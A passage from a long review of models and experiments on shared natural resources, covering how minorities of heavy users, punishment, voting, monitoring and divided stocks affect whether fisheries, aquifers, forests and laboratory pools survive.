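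They also considered a greedy community, which always uses the resource heavily. The result depends on the same comparison as in Paarporn and Nelson's model. If the responsive community's restoration rate is higher than the greedy one's extraction rate, the loops continue, but they pass closer to depletion as the two rates get closer. Suppose that the responsive community can restore at 2 and extract at 1, that each behaviour's greatest advantage over the other is 1, and that behaviour and the resource change equally fast. Half of the responsive community conserves at the start, and the resource is half full. The resource then falls to 30% in each cycle if the greedy community takes nothing, to 14% if it extracts at 1.5, and to 5% if it extracts at 1.9.

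Above 2, the resource collapses because it declines even when the whole responsive community conserves. This rules out paths that keep cycling, a possibility Kawano and colleagues left open.

As in the single-population model, the endless loops depend on payoffs that swap exactly between a full and an empty resource. Paarporn and Nelson excluded such payoffs by requiring that population 1 be able to hold the resource steady alone. Betz and colleagues also attribute the loops in the earlier two-community models to this symmetry, and conclude that without it the system normally settles.

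In a 2024 model, users meet members of both their own community and another one. Each community has a resource for contacts inside it, and a third resource serves contacts between the two. Most of the analysis assumes that the communities are identical. If the resources differ in how easily conserving users restore them, no fraction of conserving users can hold all of them steady, so at least one ends up full or empty. In one example, the resources inside the communities hold steady when 11% of users conserve, and the one between them needs 17%. If less than about 68% of all contacts are between communities, 11% of users end up conserving and the resource between them runs out. Above that level, 17% conserve, the resource between the communities survives at an intermediate level, and the ones inside fill up.

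When the communities differ and most contacts cross between them, the starting state can decide which one conserves. In one case, where 95% of contacts cross and conserving users restore the three resources at different speeds, one starting state leads to 22% of community 1 conserving and nobody in community 2, and another leads to the reverse. The two communities have the same payoffs, so a population can end up not conserving because the other was conserving first, without any difference in character or policy.

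### How far the condition carries over to real resources

The extraction-versus-restoration condition rests on some strong assumptions. One, shared with the model of Weitz and colleagues, is that the resource does not grow on its own. This may suit an irrigation canal that users have to maintain, or a forest that they replant, but fish recover fastest when nobody is fishing. If the resource also regrew at a rate of 0.25, in the same units, population 2 would have to extract at more than 1, instead of 0.75, to be sure of destroying it. Applying the condition to a fishery without counting natural growth overstates the damage a non-conserving minority can do. The model also assumes that extraction becomes very slow as the resource approaches its maximum, whereas a real fleet catches most when fish are plentiful.

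The greedy group is also fixed. Members of population 1 never see what population 2 earns and never join it. Under the stronger policy, the share of population 1 that conserves rises from 57% to 100% even as the resource halves. A government might find it hard to keep paying for a policy that mostly benefits its neighbours.

Greedy authorities know the restoration rate exactly and see what the others extract. The error they can make without destroying the resource depends on how many there are. Under the policy where the resource can sustain a total extraction of 0.3125, a single authority could overestimate that figure by nearly 100%, but nine could overestimate it by only 11%. Under the stronger policy, total extraction is already at the limit, so any overestimate eventually destroys the resource.

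The authorities are also perfectly patient, because they care only about the level at which the resource settles. If an authority extracting at 0.75 under the stronger policy doubles its rate, with the resource at 0.091 and ε at 0.1, its income doubles at once and then shrinks by about 7% per time unit. An authority that discounts the future by more than that prefers to double its rate and let the resource collapse. This cutoff is close to the rate at which a fully conserving population 1 could rebuild a sparse resource, much like the extinction condition in the harvesting games. Greedy authorities in this model limit their extraction to protect their own future income, and population 1 cannot make a short-sighted one do the same.

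## Models with punishment, exclusion and divided resources

In Paarporn and Nelson's model, a conserving population can respond to a greedy one only by cutting its own use further. Real users can also punish a neighbour who takes too much, refuse to help them, or keep them off the water. Whether these responses contain a minority of heavy users depends on who bears the burden of acting and how many heavy users there are when the others start to act.

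### Punishing at one's own cost

Sethi and Somanathan (1996), in *The Evolution of Social Norms in Common Property Resource Use*, modelled a group with three kinds of user, in which the behaviours that pay better spread. Heavy users take a lot. Cooperators take little and leave the others alone. Enforcers take just as little and also punish every heavy user, for example by damaging their gear. Each punishment costs the heavy user δ and the enforcer γ, so in a group of n users

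heavy user's payoff = income from heavy use − δ × n × share of enforcers

enforcer's payoff = income from light use − γ × n × share of heavy users

An enforcer's costs rise with the number of heavy users, so punishing is cheap when there are few of them and expensive when there are many. A few heavy users cannot spread if the share of enforcers is above

(extra income from heavy use) / (δ × n)

In Sethi and Somanathan's numerical example, n is 10, δ is 0.8 and γ is 0.1. By their formulas, a heavy user earns about 1.56 more than a light one when heavy use is very rare. The threshold is therefore 1.56/8, or just under 20%, so two enforcers among ten users are enough. The table shows what each kind of user earns in four such groups.

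| Heavy users | Enforcers | Cooperators | Heavy user earns | Enforcer earns | Cooperator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1.67 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | −0.25 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.68 | none |

In the third group, the heavy users do worst, so their share falls at first. But the enforcers also dwindle, because they earn much less than the cooperators, who get the same protection without punishing anyone. By the model's equations, when the share of heavy users has dropped from 50% to about 25%, only about 14% of users are still enforcers, which is too few to stop heavy use from then spreading to everyone. If the group had started with 25% enforcers and 25% cooperators, the heavy users would have disappeared and about 36% of the group would have ended up as enforcers. The group with 20% enforcers would also have eliminated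 heavy use if punishing had not reduced the enforcers' earnings.

The outcome therefore depends on the starting share of each type. A population of only heavy users is always stable, because a lone enforcer lowers its own payoff by punishing everyone and deters nobody. A population without heavy users is stable only if it contains enough enforcers.

Enforcers and cooperators earn the same once the heavy users are gone, so nothing keeps the number of enforcers up. Sethi and Somanathan tested this by continually replacing a small part of the population with newcomers. When the newcomers were equally likely to be of any kind, restraint survived, and fewer than 1% of users were heavy users even at the highest replacement rate they tried. If all the newcomers are heavy users, restraint eventually breaks down, because each round of punishment leaves slightly fewer enforcers.

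The threshold rises if the price of the resource goes up, harvesting equipment improves, or contact with the outside world makes people care less about their neighbours' disapproval. In the example, the threshold doubles to about 39% if the extra income from heavy use doubles. If that income grows more than about fivefold, heavy use is worthwhile even when everyone else is an enforcer. Such a change may have no visible effect for years and then bring a rapid breakdown. Reversing the change afterwards does not restore restraint, because by then everyone is a heavy user.

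When Sethi and Somanathan let the resource stock grow and shrink in their model, they found that a breakdown of cooperation lowers the stock and can wipe it out. Extinction is possible only if harvesting is still profitable when the stock is too small to recover.

They illustrate the danger with the forests of Kumaun in northern India, which villages had long managed as common property. The colonial government took over vast areas of forest between 1911 and 1917 and met with mass protests and fires. In 1925 it opened the less valuable oak forests to all residents of the region, so villagers could no longer keep outsiders away, and the law protected those who broke local custom. By 1931 the conservator of forests was writing that the oak was "melting away in Kumaun like an iceberg on the equator".

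### Refusing to help

People can also punish by withdrawing favours. Tavoni, Schlüter and Levin (2011), in *The survival of the conformist*, modelled fifty farmers who pump irrigation water from one aquifer. Those who keep to an agreed limit refuse to help those who pump more, for instance by not lending them machinery or transport for the harvest.

The loss to a heavy user is ω × (heavy income − light income) / heavy income. The factor ω is close to zero when few farmers keep to the limit, rises steeply once enough do, and levels off at 0.34. The gain from heavy pumping is heavy income minus light income, so the loss exceeds the gain, and restraint spreads, when ω is larger than the heavy user's total income. Otherwise restraint declines.

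The table gives the outcomes, calculated from their equations and parameters, for three levels of heavy pumping. The last level is what a self-interested farmer would pump.

| Heavy user's pumping, relative to the limit | Lasting share of heavy users | Water level, as a share of capacity | Water level if everyone pumps heavily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 0% | 42% | 25% |
| 2.5 times | 18% | 36% | 20% |
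| 3.8 times | 31% | 26% | 13% |

In all three cases, restraint survives only if at most about 40% of farmers start as heavy users, assuming the water level has time to adjust. Above that, everyone ends up pumping heavily.

In the second and third rows, heavy users persist without taking over. When they are few, the aquifer is fuller and heavy pumping earns them more than they lose when others refuse to help them, so their number grows. As they become more common, the water level falls and heavy pumping earns less. Their losses from refused help also shrink, but more slowly, until the gain and the loss balance.

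In the model, variable rainfall helps the farmers who keep to the limit. It lowers the average water level, which reduces heavy users' income, but it doesn't weaken the refusals. This result follows from the model's formulas and may not hold where drought makes people desperate.

Tavoni and colleagues assume that water flows into the aquifer at a constant rate, so it never runs dry. Their model therefore cannot show whether refusing help would save a stock that can collapse. They also assume that people lose nothing by refusing help, but Sethi and Somanathan point out that someone who shuns a neighbour loses the benefit of dealing with them. In *Ostracism and Common Pool Resource Management in a Developing Country*, a laboratory study, young Ghanaian fishers overfished less when a group could vote to expel members, even though expulsion was costly.

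### Guards and inspectors

Many communities pay guards, which spreads the cost of enforcement over everyone. In *Guards vs Vigilantes*, Breen and Tavoni replaced Sethi and Somanathan's enforcers with guards who do not harvest and live on a tax. When there are no heavy users, guards earn as much as other people only if their share of the population equals the tax rate. The tax also takes part of what a heavy user gains, so fewer guards are needed. In the ten-user example, ignoring the small change in total harvest, a tax of about 16% supports enough guards to deter heavy use, whereas 20% of users would otherwise have to be enforcers.

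Guards also make a worse outcome possible, in which everyone else overuses the resource and accepts the punishment because they gain more from the extra harvest than they lose by being punished. The guards stay because they still earn a living from the tax. Breen and Tavoni assume that everyone pays the tax, though a user who evades it while others pay is also a free rider.

*Punishment and inspection for governing the commons in a feedback-evolving game* (Chen and Szolnoki, 2018) models a shared resource monitored by outside inspectors. A thousand users share a stock with logistic growth, and each may legally take an amount proportional to the stock. Violators take 1.5 times as much and risk a fine. Users remove the stock at a rate of 0.5 if everyone obeys and 0.75 if everyone violates the rule.

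| Growth rate of the stock | Expected fine | Lasting share of violators | Lasting stock, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 0.025 | 16% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.001 | 39% | 0.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 40% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 100% | 25% |

In the first row, the fine works perfectly, but the resource still collapses because people may legally take more than the stock can replace. Chen and Szolnoki conclude that limits must account for how fast a resource grows as well as how much is left.

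At a growth rate of 0.6, an unpunished population would destroy the stock. An expected fine above about 0.042 stops all violations. A smaller fine leaves some violators and can leave the stock at only 0.4% of capacity, but the stock never quite reaches zero. The fine stays the same while the extra catch shrinks with the stock, so violating the rule becomes unprofitable once the stock is low enough.

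The starting share of violators does not matter in this model, unlike in Sethi and Somanathan's, because each violator faces the same chance of being caught regardless of how many others there are. Real inspectors, however, have limited time. Suppose the growth rate is 1 and inspectors can fine at most 40 people per unit of time, at 0.5 each. If there are 100 violators, each expects to lose 0.2 in fines and gains about 0.12 from the extra catch, so violations decline. If there are 800, each expects to lose only 0.025 and gains 0.075, so violations spread. Limited inspection therefore makes the outcome depend on the starting share again, with violations spreading only above a threshold.

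Corruption weakens the fine in a similar way. Chen and Szolnoki assume that every violator who is caught pays in full. Suppose the growth rate is 0.6, the chance of being caught is one half and the fine is 0.5, but inspectors accept a bribe instead. If the bribe is less than a sixth of the fine, violations return even though the official fine is unchanged. With a bribe of a tenth of the fine, 16% of users end up as violators and the stock falls to 10% of capacity, as in the third row of the table.

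Some users may also gain so much from breaking the rules that they are willing to pay the fine. Suppose the inspectors are still honest and the fine is the same, but violators take six times the legal amount instead of 1.5 times. The fine no longer deters them, and 1.6% of users are then enough to hold the stock at 10% of capacity instead of 17%. A fine proportional to the excess would be ten times as large and would deter them. A flat fine suits a community where everyone breaks the rules by about the same amount, but it is weak against a few users with much bigger boats.

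### Responding to a partner's last move

Users who deal with the same person repeatedly can respond to what that person did last time. Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games*, describe each user by the probability p of conserving after the partner conserved and the probability q of conserving after the partner did not. Small changes in p and q spread through the population if they raise a user's long-run payoff, and payoffs depend on the state of the resource.

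Suppose for simplicity that the resource stays at one level, and that conserving costs a user c and gives the partner b. Their equations then imply that users become more willing to conserve when

p − q > c/b

The difference p − q measures how much a user's restraint raises the chance that the partner will show restraint next. If it is small, partners treat conserving and heavy users much the same, so a user does better by not conserving.

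Suppose c is 1, b is 3, p starts at 0.6 and q starts at 0.3. The difference between p and q is 0.3, just below the required 0.33, so the share of encounters in which users conserve falls from 43% to about 32%. If an institution fines each act of heavy use 0.2, the required difference falls to 0.27, and restraint spreads until everyone conserves every time. A reward of 0.2 for each act of conserving has the same effect in these equations, but it costs the institution more when most people conserve. A small incentive can therefore have a large effect when users already respond to one another.

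In the full model, the resource changes along with behaviour. Mandal and colleagues examined how rewards and punishments, separately and together, can prevent collapse even when heavy users gain more than restrained ones while the resource is full. They also found that the levels of restraint and of the resource can oscillate stably.

Retaliating in kind suits pairs better than large groups. A fisher who responds to one neighbour's overfishing by overfishing too also harms the eighteen others on the lake, who may retaliate in turn.

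### Borders

Dividing a resource confines the damage that heavy users do. If the earlier lake, where each boat lands a fixed 4 or 12 tonnes a year, were four separate ponds with five boats each, each pond could replace at most 25 tonnes a year. Five conserving boats take 20 tonnes, and the fish stock in their pond settles at 181 tonnes. Replacing one of them with a heavy boat raises the catch to 28 tonnes and eventually empties that pond.

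If all five heavy boats are in one pond, that pond collapses, but the fifteen conserving boats in the other ponds keep fishing as before. In the undivided lake, the same five boats caused a collapse for all twenty. Dividing the lake can also make things worse, because the undivided lake could sustain two heavy boats, but the same two in different ponds would empty both ponds.

Borders help most when heavy users are concentrated in a few places, or when other users can expel them. If the four conserving boats in a pond expel the heavy one, they together take 16 tonnes a year, and the pond recovers as long as it still holds more than 50 tonnes. Borders also have to stop the owner of a heavy boat from moving to the next pond when the first is empty.

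*Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (Zandee, Waring and Ringsmuth, 2026) simulates users who can form and defend such territories. Five hundred users start in ten clusters on a grid of 41 by 41 patches. They harvest, grow, reproduce, fight over land and die when they run out of energy. Restrained users never harvest beyond the maximum sustainable yield, and unrestrained ones take as much as they physically can. Users also differ in whom they attack, whom they let harvest on their land, and whether they monitor those they share with and exclude the ones who take too much. Users occasionally copy a larger neighbour.

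In one version, each patch has its own stock, and in the other, everyone draws on a single stock of the same total size. With local stocks, 98% of runs lasted the full 1,000 steps. With one global stock, every run ended in collapse, after a mean of 123 steps.

In the local runs, the total mass of the users peaked after about 25 steps on average, and by step 100 only about 40% of it was left. Unrestrained users had used up the resource around them and died out. The restrained users who had defended their land survived and spread slowly into the empty areas as the resource gradually returned.

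Zandee and colleagues measured the effect of restraint on users' success within their group separately from its effect on the success of whole groups. In the first half of the local runs, restrained users did better than unrestrained members of their own group in only 12% of the time intervals. Groups with more restrained members did better than other groups in 96% of the intervals, and this effect was larger than the one within groups. With a global stock, everyone else could use whatever a restrained group left, and both effects mostly worked against restraint.

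Borders were not enough without monitoring, because users who shared their land but did not check on one another let unrestrained group members take more than their share. In the long run, the most common strategy combined defending the group's land against outsiders, sharing it within the group, and monitoring its use. Users who attacked everyone, including members of their own group, soon died out.

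The local version of the model both divides the resource and lets users decide who harvests on their land. The global version does neither, so the simulation cannot show how a single large stock would fare if its users could exclude one another. Users start in clusters of people who follow the same rules, which gives group rules an initial advantage. They cannot foresee a collapse or negotiate an agreement, so the global result describes what happens when nobody plans. Zandee and colleagues do not regard global collapse as inevitable, and cite the protection of the ozone layer as a case in which countries deliberately cooperated to avoid it.

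## Experiments with people

In the models so far, the modeller decides how many users are greedy and how the rest respond. Experiments can measure both. Researchers usually give volunteers a small shared pool and pay them according to what they take from it, so holding back costs them real money.

### Five people and a pool of 100

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) reports the experiment that bears most directly on a destructive minority. Five strangers share a pool of 100 units, and each privately takes between 0 and 20. If they take 50 or less in total, the pool refills to 100 for the next five people. If they take more, it does not refill, and all later groups get nothing. Each group, called a "generation", plays once. After each generation there is an 80% chance that another follows, so a chain lasts five generations on average.

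Each player's earnings depend only on what that player takes, so nobody gains by leaving anything behind. Restraint benefits only the chain as a whole, which can expect 250 units in total if every generation takes 50, compared with 100 if the first generation empties the pool.

Hauser and colleagues recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and started 20 pools. They counted anyone who took no more than a fair share of 10 units as a cooperator. Among the players who found a full pool, 68% cooperated. Yet only four of the 18 pools whose chain went on to a second generation had refilled. Two were full for the third generation and none for the fourth. Of the 480 people in the chains, 350 found an empty pool.

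On average, players took 11.5 units, only 15% more than the fair share, but a group needs nearly everyone to hold back. If 68% of people conserve, the chance that five people drawn at random all do so is 0.68 to the fifth power, or about 15%. Four of the 18 groups, or 22%, sustained the pool. The difference could be due to luck, or to players who took less than 10 units and left room for someone else's small excess. By the same calculation, 34% of groups contain one heavy user and 32% contain two. About two thirds of groups therefore have a conserving majority and are still in danger, which fits Hauser and colleagues' report that a minority exhausted the pool in most groups.

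If conserving users take their full fair share, the critical share is zero, because even one heavy user pushes the total over the limit. If one player takes 20, the other four have to average 7.5 to compensate. If two take 20, the other three have to average 3.3. Players decided privately and at the same time, so nobody could know whether they needed to cut back that much.

### Why a vote saved the pool

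Hauser and colleagues changed one rule in 20 new pools, so that each of the five players proposed an amount between 0 and 20 and everyone received the median proposal. This is a hard test for voting because the players will not use the pool again. Selfish people who expect to reuse a resource may vote for a limit that binds everybody, but a selfish player in this game should propose 20. All 20 pools nevertheless lasted to the end of their chains.

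Hauser and colleagues give two reasons why voting helps. It lets three conserving users overrule two heavy ones, and it reassures conditional cooperators, who might otherwise fear that others will take more while they hold back. Under voting, 88% of players proposed 10 units or fewer.

| Rule | Share who choose 10 or fewer | Chance that a group refills the pool | Chance that the pool survives 15 groups |
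|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone decides alone | 68% | 15% | almost none |
| Median vote, nobody changes their mind | 68% | 81% | 4% |
| Median vote, as people actually voted | 88% | 99% | 81% |

The first row assumes that conserving users take exactly 10. Most of the improvement in a single generation comes from counting votes, but over many generations the pool's survival also depends on the extra people who chose restraint. If a pool has an 81% chance of surviving each generation, its chance of surviving fifteen in a row is about 4%.

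The reassurance explanation is plausible, but the data also fit a less flattering one. If the other four players each propose 10 with a probability of 88% and 20 otherwise, they split evenly only about 7% of the time, and only then does the fifth vote decide the outcome. A player who proposes 10 instead of 20 therefore gives up less than one unit on average, while a player who actually takes 10 instead of 20 gives up ten. Some people may have voted generously because they gave up so little by doing so, although the pool refills whatever their motive.

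Voting also protected the pool when the game was harder. When the chance of another generation was lowered to 70% and 60%, the pool survived in 94% and 89% of cases. When the sustainable take was cut from 50 units to 40 and then 30, it survived in 81% and 71%. Without a vote, it survived in 6%. Voting would probably have a greater advantage in larger groups. If 68% of people conserve, the chance that all 21 members of a group do is about 0.03%, but the chance that a majority does is about 96%.

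These results depend on the vote binding everyone. In a third version, the median vote of three players bound only those three, and the other two took what they liked without knowing the result. If one outsider takes 10 units and the other 20, the three voters can take only 6 each for the pool to refill. If both outsiders take 20, the voters can take only 3 each. In the first generation, 14 of the 20 pools still refilled, compared with 4 of 20 without any vote.

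Chains differ in length by chance, so Hauser and colleagues resampled their players' real decisions to simulate 10,000 pools over 15 generations. The survival rate was 1.5% under partial voting and 84% under full voting. The gap is this wide because the risk of collapse compounds over generations. These rates correspond to a chance of surviving each generation of about 76% under partial voting and 99% under full voting.

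Hauser and colleagues compare partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that bound only some countries. They also found that, among 128 countries, more democratic ones had more sustainable energy policies. This correlation is at best weak evidence that voting made the difference, because democracies differ from other countries in many other ways.

### People who give a little less than their neighbours

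Each person plays this game only once and never sees a neighbour's take, so heavy users do damage almost entirely through what they take, not by influencing others. To study the effect of example, researchers need people who can watch one another over several rounds. Most have used a public goods game, in which players decide how much to put into a shared project instead of how much to take out of a shared pool. Keeping one's money in this game corresponds to heavy use of a shared resource.

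In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) ran such a game with 140 students in Zurich. Each member of a group of four had 20 tokens. A token in the project paid 0.4 to every member, earning the group 1.6 but its owner only 0.4, so someone interested only in money would keep all 20.

In one part of the experiment, students filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three. The payment rule gave them a reason to answer honestly. Conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, made up 55% of the students. Free riders, who entered zero everywhere, made up 23%. Another 12% gave more as others gave more, but only up to a point, after which they gave less. The remaining 10% followed no clear pattern.

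In the other part, the same students played ten rounds in groups that changed every round, and also guessed what the others would contribute. Contributions began at about 8 tokens and dropped by roughly 0.6 a round. They fell in all six sessions.

It is tempting to blame the free riders. Fischbacher and Gächter argue instead that cooperation would have unravelled without them, because most conditional cooperators want to give somewhat less than the people around them. Averaged over all students, the tables come to

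contribution = 0.96 + 0.425 × (average contribution expected from the others)

A student who expects 8 tokens from the others therefore gives about 4.4. If everyone follows this rule and expects each round to repeat the last, contributions go from 8 to 4.4, 2.8 and 2.1, and settle near 1.7. The real decline was slower because students only partly revised their expectations, with a weight of about 0.42 on what they had just seen and 0.57 on what they had believed before, and because they gave more in play than in their tables. When Fischbacher and Gächter simulated a population in which everyone followed the average rule, contributions fell about as fast as with the real mix of types, except in the last rounds.

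The simulation doesn't fully remove free riders, because everyone in it follows an average rule that includes the free riders' zeros. Without the free riders, the rule is about 1.24 + 0.55 × (expected average), and contributions fall from 8 tokens to 2.8 instead of 1.7. So the main claim holds, since contributions would drift down even in a population with no free riders. But free riders both speed up the drift and lower the level where it ends.

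### Bad apples

In *One bad apple*, de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2014) studied how much one selfish member harms a group. They first measured each participant's type, then deliberately formed some groups of a single type and some mixed groups. This matters because when groups form by chance, a low contributor may be reacting to the others rather than causing them to contribute less.

Groups with more selfish members did worse because the selfish members contributed less and the conditional cooperators in their groups also cut back. The conditional cooperators cut back more when their group had more selfish members. Telling people which types were in their group did not change these results.

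Fischbacher and Gächter's averages give a rough idea of how large the two effects could be. The table shows where contributions settle if the other members of a group of four all follow the rule without free riders and each expects the next round to repeat the last.

| Free riders in the group | Each other member gives | Group total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 11.1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
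| 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In this illustration, the first free rider lowers the total by about 5.2 tokens. Of these, 2.8 are the free rider's own missing contribution, and 2.4 are lost because the other three contribute less in response.

The same reaction emptied the lake once two neighbours copied a single heavy boat. The experiments support the idea that many people respond this way. They do not show how fast fishers would do so, since fishers may not know what their neighbours catch and cannot buy a bigger boat overnight.

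### Do heavy users care?

In Hauser and colleagues' data, most of the people who would have taken too much in private apparently proposed restraint when they had a vote. This suggests a more complicated picture than Hauser and colleagues' description of selfish players and a prosocial majority. Perhaps many heavy users care about the pool but doubt that the others will protect it.

Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026), in *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, tested the effect of sharing a pool with others by comparing generations of one person with generations of three. The pool held 60 units, refilled if a generation took 30 or less, and could last five generations. A person alone could take up to 60 units, while people in groups of three could take up to 20 each and could not talk. The researchers set the payment per unit so that taking half of one's maximum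 instead of all of it cost €4.50 in both versions.

In the first generation, 97.8% of people conserved when alone, compared with 69.9% in groups of three. In the middle generations, 96.4% conserved when alone and 76.4% in groups of three. Conserving in a group of three protects three successors rather than one, so people who cared about strangers had, if anything, more reason to conserve there.

Multiplying the rates for single deciders gives a pool that lasts 4.7 generations out of five on average. The same calculation gives about 1.6 for groups of three, and Bayle and colleagues report 1.7. The chance that three people all conserve is only 34% at the first generation's rate. When Bayle and colleagues drew groups at random from the actual decisions, the pools lasted longer than calculated, because a sizeable minority took much less than the fair share of 10, often around 5, which made up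 for others who took too much.

To explain the difference between the two versions, they propose a condition for restraint. Let z be the most a player can take without pushing the group over the limit. The player takes z instead of the full 20 when

(weight on future generations) × (belief that the others will hold back) ≥ (20 − z) / (50 − z)

If z is 10, the right-hand side is 0.25, so someone whose weight on the future is 0.4 conserves only if they think there is at least a 62.5% chance that the others will hold back. If another player is likely to take 15, z drops to 5 and the right-hand side rises to 0.33. A person deciding alone doesn't have to worry about what others will take, so a modest concern for the future is enough for them to conserve.

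Bayle and colleagues did not ask players what they expected of the others, so this explanation remains untested. They mention another that fits equally well, which is that people in a group can excuse taking more by telling themselves that others will save the pool anyway. Under the first explanation, heavy users expect too little of their neighbours, whereas under the second they expect, or pretend to expect, a lot.

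An older experiment did measure expectations and found them too optimistic. In *An intergenerational common pool resource experiment* (Fischer, Irlenbusch and Sadrieh, 2004), groups of three chose how much effort to put into harvesting a stock that they then passed on to the next group. In the basic game, each person could put in up to 8 units. Joint earnings are highest at 3 units each, but three purely self-interested players would each put in 6 and earn half as much. Players did better than they would have under pure self-interest, but worse than under the best joint plan.

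When the stock grew slowly, so that players had to hold back a lot to pass it on intact, they expected more restraint from one another than players in a single-generation game did. Most of them then took more than they expected the others to take. Fischer and colleagues conclude that knowing a resource is hard to sustain encouraged people to free ride. They warn against relying on voluntary restraint merely because surveys find wide approval of sustainable use.

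The two experiments may disagree partly because their rules create opposite incentives. In Fischer and colleagues' game, extra effort earns more when the others hold back, so players who expect restraint have a reason to take more. In the game with a limit of 30 units, a player's earnings do not depend on the others, and restraint helps only if the others show it too, so players who expect the others to take too much have less reason to conserve. Whether it helps to tell people that their neighbours are careful may therefore depend on the resource.

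Bayle and colleagues give the stronger evidence that most heavy users care about the future, because the people who decided alone bore the full loss from their generosity. But their players were visitors to public science events in Montpellier and were probably more concerned about the environment than the average person, so a rate of 98% is unlikely to hold for a trawler fleet.

### Talk and fines

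If doubt about others is a large part of the problem, then talking should help, even when nobody can enforce promises. The political philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that agreements without force behind them were only words. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested that view in laboratory commons and concluded that self-governance is possible.

Their work belongs to a series of experiments that began in the late 1980s. Players who decided anonymously overharvested heavily, much as economic theory predicts. They overharvested much less when they could talk face to face, although they still chose in private afterwards. Letting them pay a fee to fine one another raised the harvest's total value, but the fees and fines often exceeded the gain. Groups had a net gain when they could also discuss the system and decide whether to have fines and how large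 to make them.

The resource in those early experiments did not change from round to round. *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which it did. Groups of five people moved figures around a computer grid in real time, collecting tokens worth 2 cents each. The grid started with 210 tokens, and new ones grew fastest where some but not all of the neighbouring cells held tokens. A group that kept the grid about half full until near the end of a four-minute period could collect about 665 tokens, or $2.66 each. A group that stripped the grid at once would get little more than 210 tokens, or about 84 cents each.

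Groups that could neither talk nor fine one another emptied the grid in about 90 seconds. They emptied it even faster in their second and third periods, so they had not learned restraint from the first and may instead have learned to hurry.

Janssen and colleagues then let some groups exchange text messages before each period, let others pay one token to remove two from another player, and let a third set do both. The 165 participants played in 33 groups.

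- Groups that could talk harvested more slowly and earned more. Many agreed to leave the grid alone for a fixed time so that tokens could grow. Groups that talked in the first three periods did not do significantly worse in the last three, when they could no longer talk.
- Groups that could only fine one another collected fewer tokens than they had before, without fines.
- Groups that had both did well, but their harvest fell once they lost both. This happened only in groups where people had used fines, which suggests that fining had worn away the agreement.

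Part of the trouble with fines was that players feared revenge. Players who could not talk to each other told the researchers that this fear kept them from fining others, and 13% of those who were fined did retaliate. When players could talk, 9% retaliated, and players mostly fined people for breaking an agreement. Players without an agreement may see a fine as another attack.

In Sethi and Somanathan's model, enforcers always know whom to punish and nobody retaliates, but in the laboratory a group first has to decide what counts as taking too much. Janssen and colleagues published average stock levels for each treatment, and these do not show whether one or two quick players started each rush or all five started together.

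### Forests in Ethiopia

A weakness of laboratory games is that the players share nothing but the game. Rustagi and colleagues (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, instead studied 49 groups in Ethiopia that already managed forests. They used an experiment to measure how many members of each group were conditional cooperators and a survey to measure how much effort members put into monitoring the forest, then compared both with the condition of the trees.

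Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had forests in better condition. Monitoring seems to be an important part of the reason, since conditional cooperators are more willing to spend time on patrol. If so, conserving users in these villages protect the forest both by taking less and by making it harder for others to take more. Heavy users then gain less and run a greater risk of being caught, so a critical share of heavy users measured in a game without patrols would be too low for these villages.

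The study could not assign cooperative people to forests at random, so a healthy forest might have made its users more cooperative, or a good location might have helped both the trees and the community. A later paper, Rustagi's *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital*, narrows down the possibilities by comparing kinds of tree. Cattle eat young broadleaf trees and avoid conifers. The benefits appeared only among young broadleaf trees, most strongly in the species cattle like best. Better soil or more rain should have helped the conifers too, so the pattern points to better control of grazing.

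Rustagi concludes that success needs both formal rules and civic-minded people to enforce them. Enforcement deters free riders and makes others more optimistic that their neighbours will cooperate, so they cooperate more themselves. Hauser and colleagues attribute the same reassurance to a binding vote, but here it depends on villagers who go out and check.

### Small stakes, short horizons and built-in thresholds

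Hauser and colleagues' players could earn at most a dollar on top of a 50-cent fee, so conserving cost them about 50 cents. Hauser and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar generosity online and in laboratories with roughly ten times the stakes. This suggests that the difference between one dollar and ten matters little, but it is little evidence of how a fisher would act who has to repay a boat loan and may lose a year's income by holding back. High stakes might make people greedier, or more careful with a resource that feeds their children, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

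The games are also short. A player in Hauser and colleagues' experiment made one decision, and even the longest of these sessions lasted only a few periods or rounds. Players had no time to set up rules, build reputations or notice a slow decline, but they also had no time to invest in better equipment, or to see a heavy user grow rich and copy that user. Longer games could therefore make collapse more or less likely.

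The threshold is the main limit on what we can conclude from the collapse rates. Taking 50 units restores the pool completely, while taking 51 destroys it permanently. Slight overfishing usually has less drastic effects. In the lake with fixed catches, a fleet that took one tonne a year too many had decades to change course. The survival of four pools out of 18 therefore can't be used to estimate how often a minority ruins a real resource.

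In another respect, the games understate how much a heavy user can take. Nobody could take more than 20 units, twice the fair share, while one large boat or pump may take many times what its neighbours do. The equal cap also hides any link between greed and capacity. If the people most inclined to take a lot are the ones who buy the big boats, a survey of attitudes would understate the danger.

Comparisons within an experiment are much more reliable than its absolute numbers. The researchers assigned people at random to decide alone or by vote, or to a generation of one or three people, so the rule explains why some groups conserved more. This explanation holds only for those who took part, and the analysis in Hauser and colleagues' study leaves out about half of the people recruited because they failed a quiz on the rules. Real commons also contain people who do not understand how fast the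 stock grows, and some of them will take too much without meaning harm.

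## Experiments with microbes

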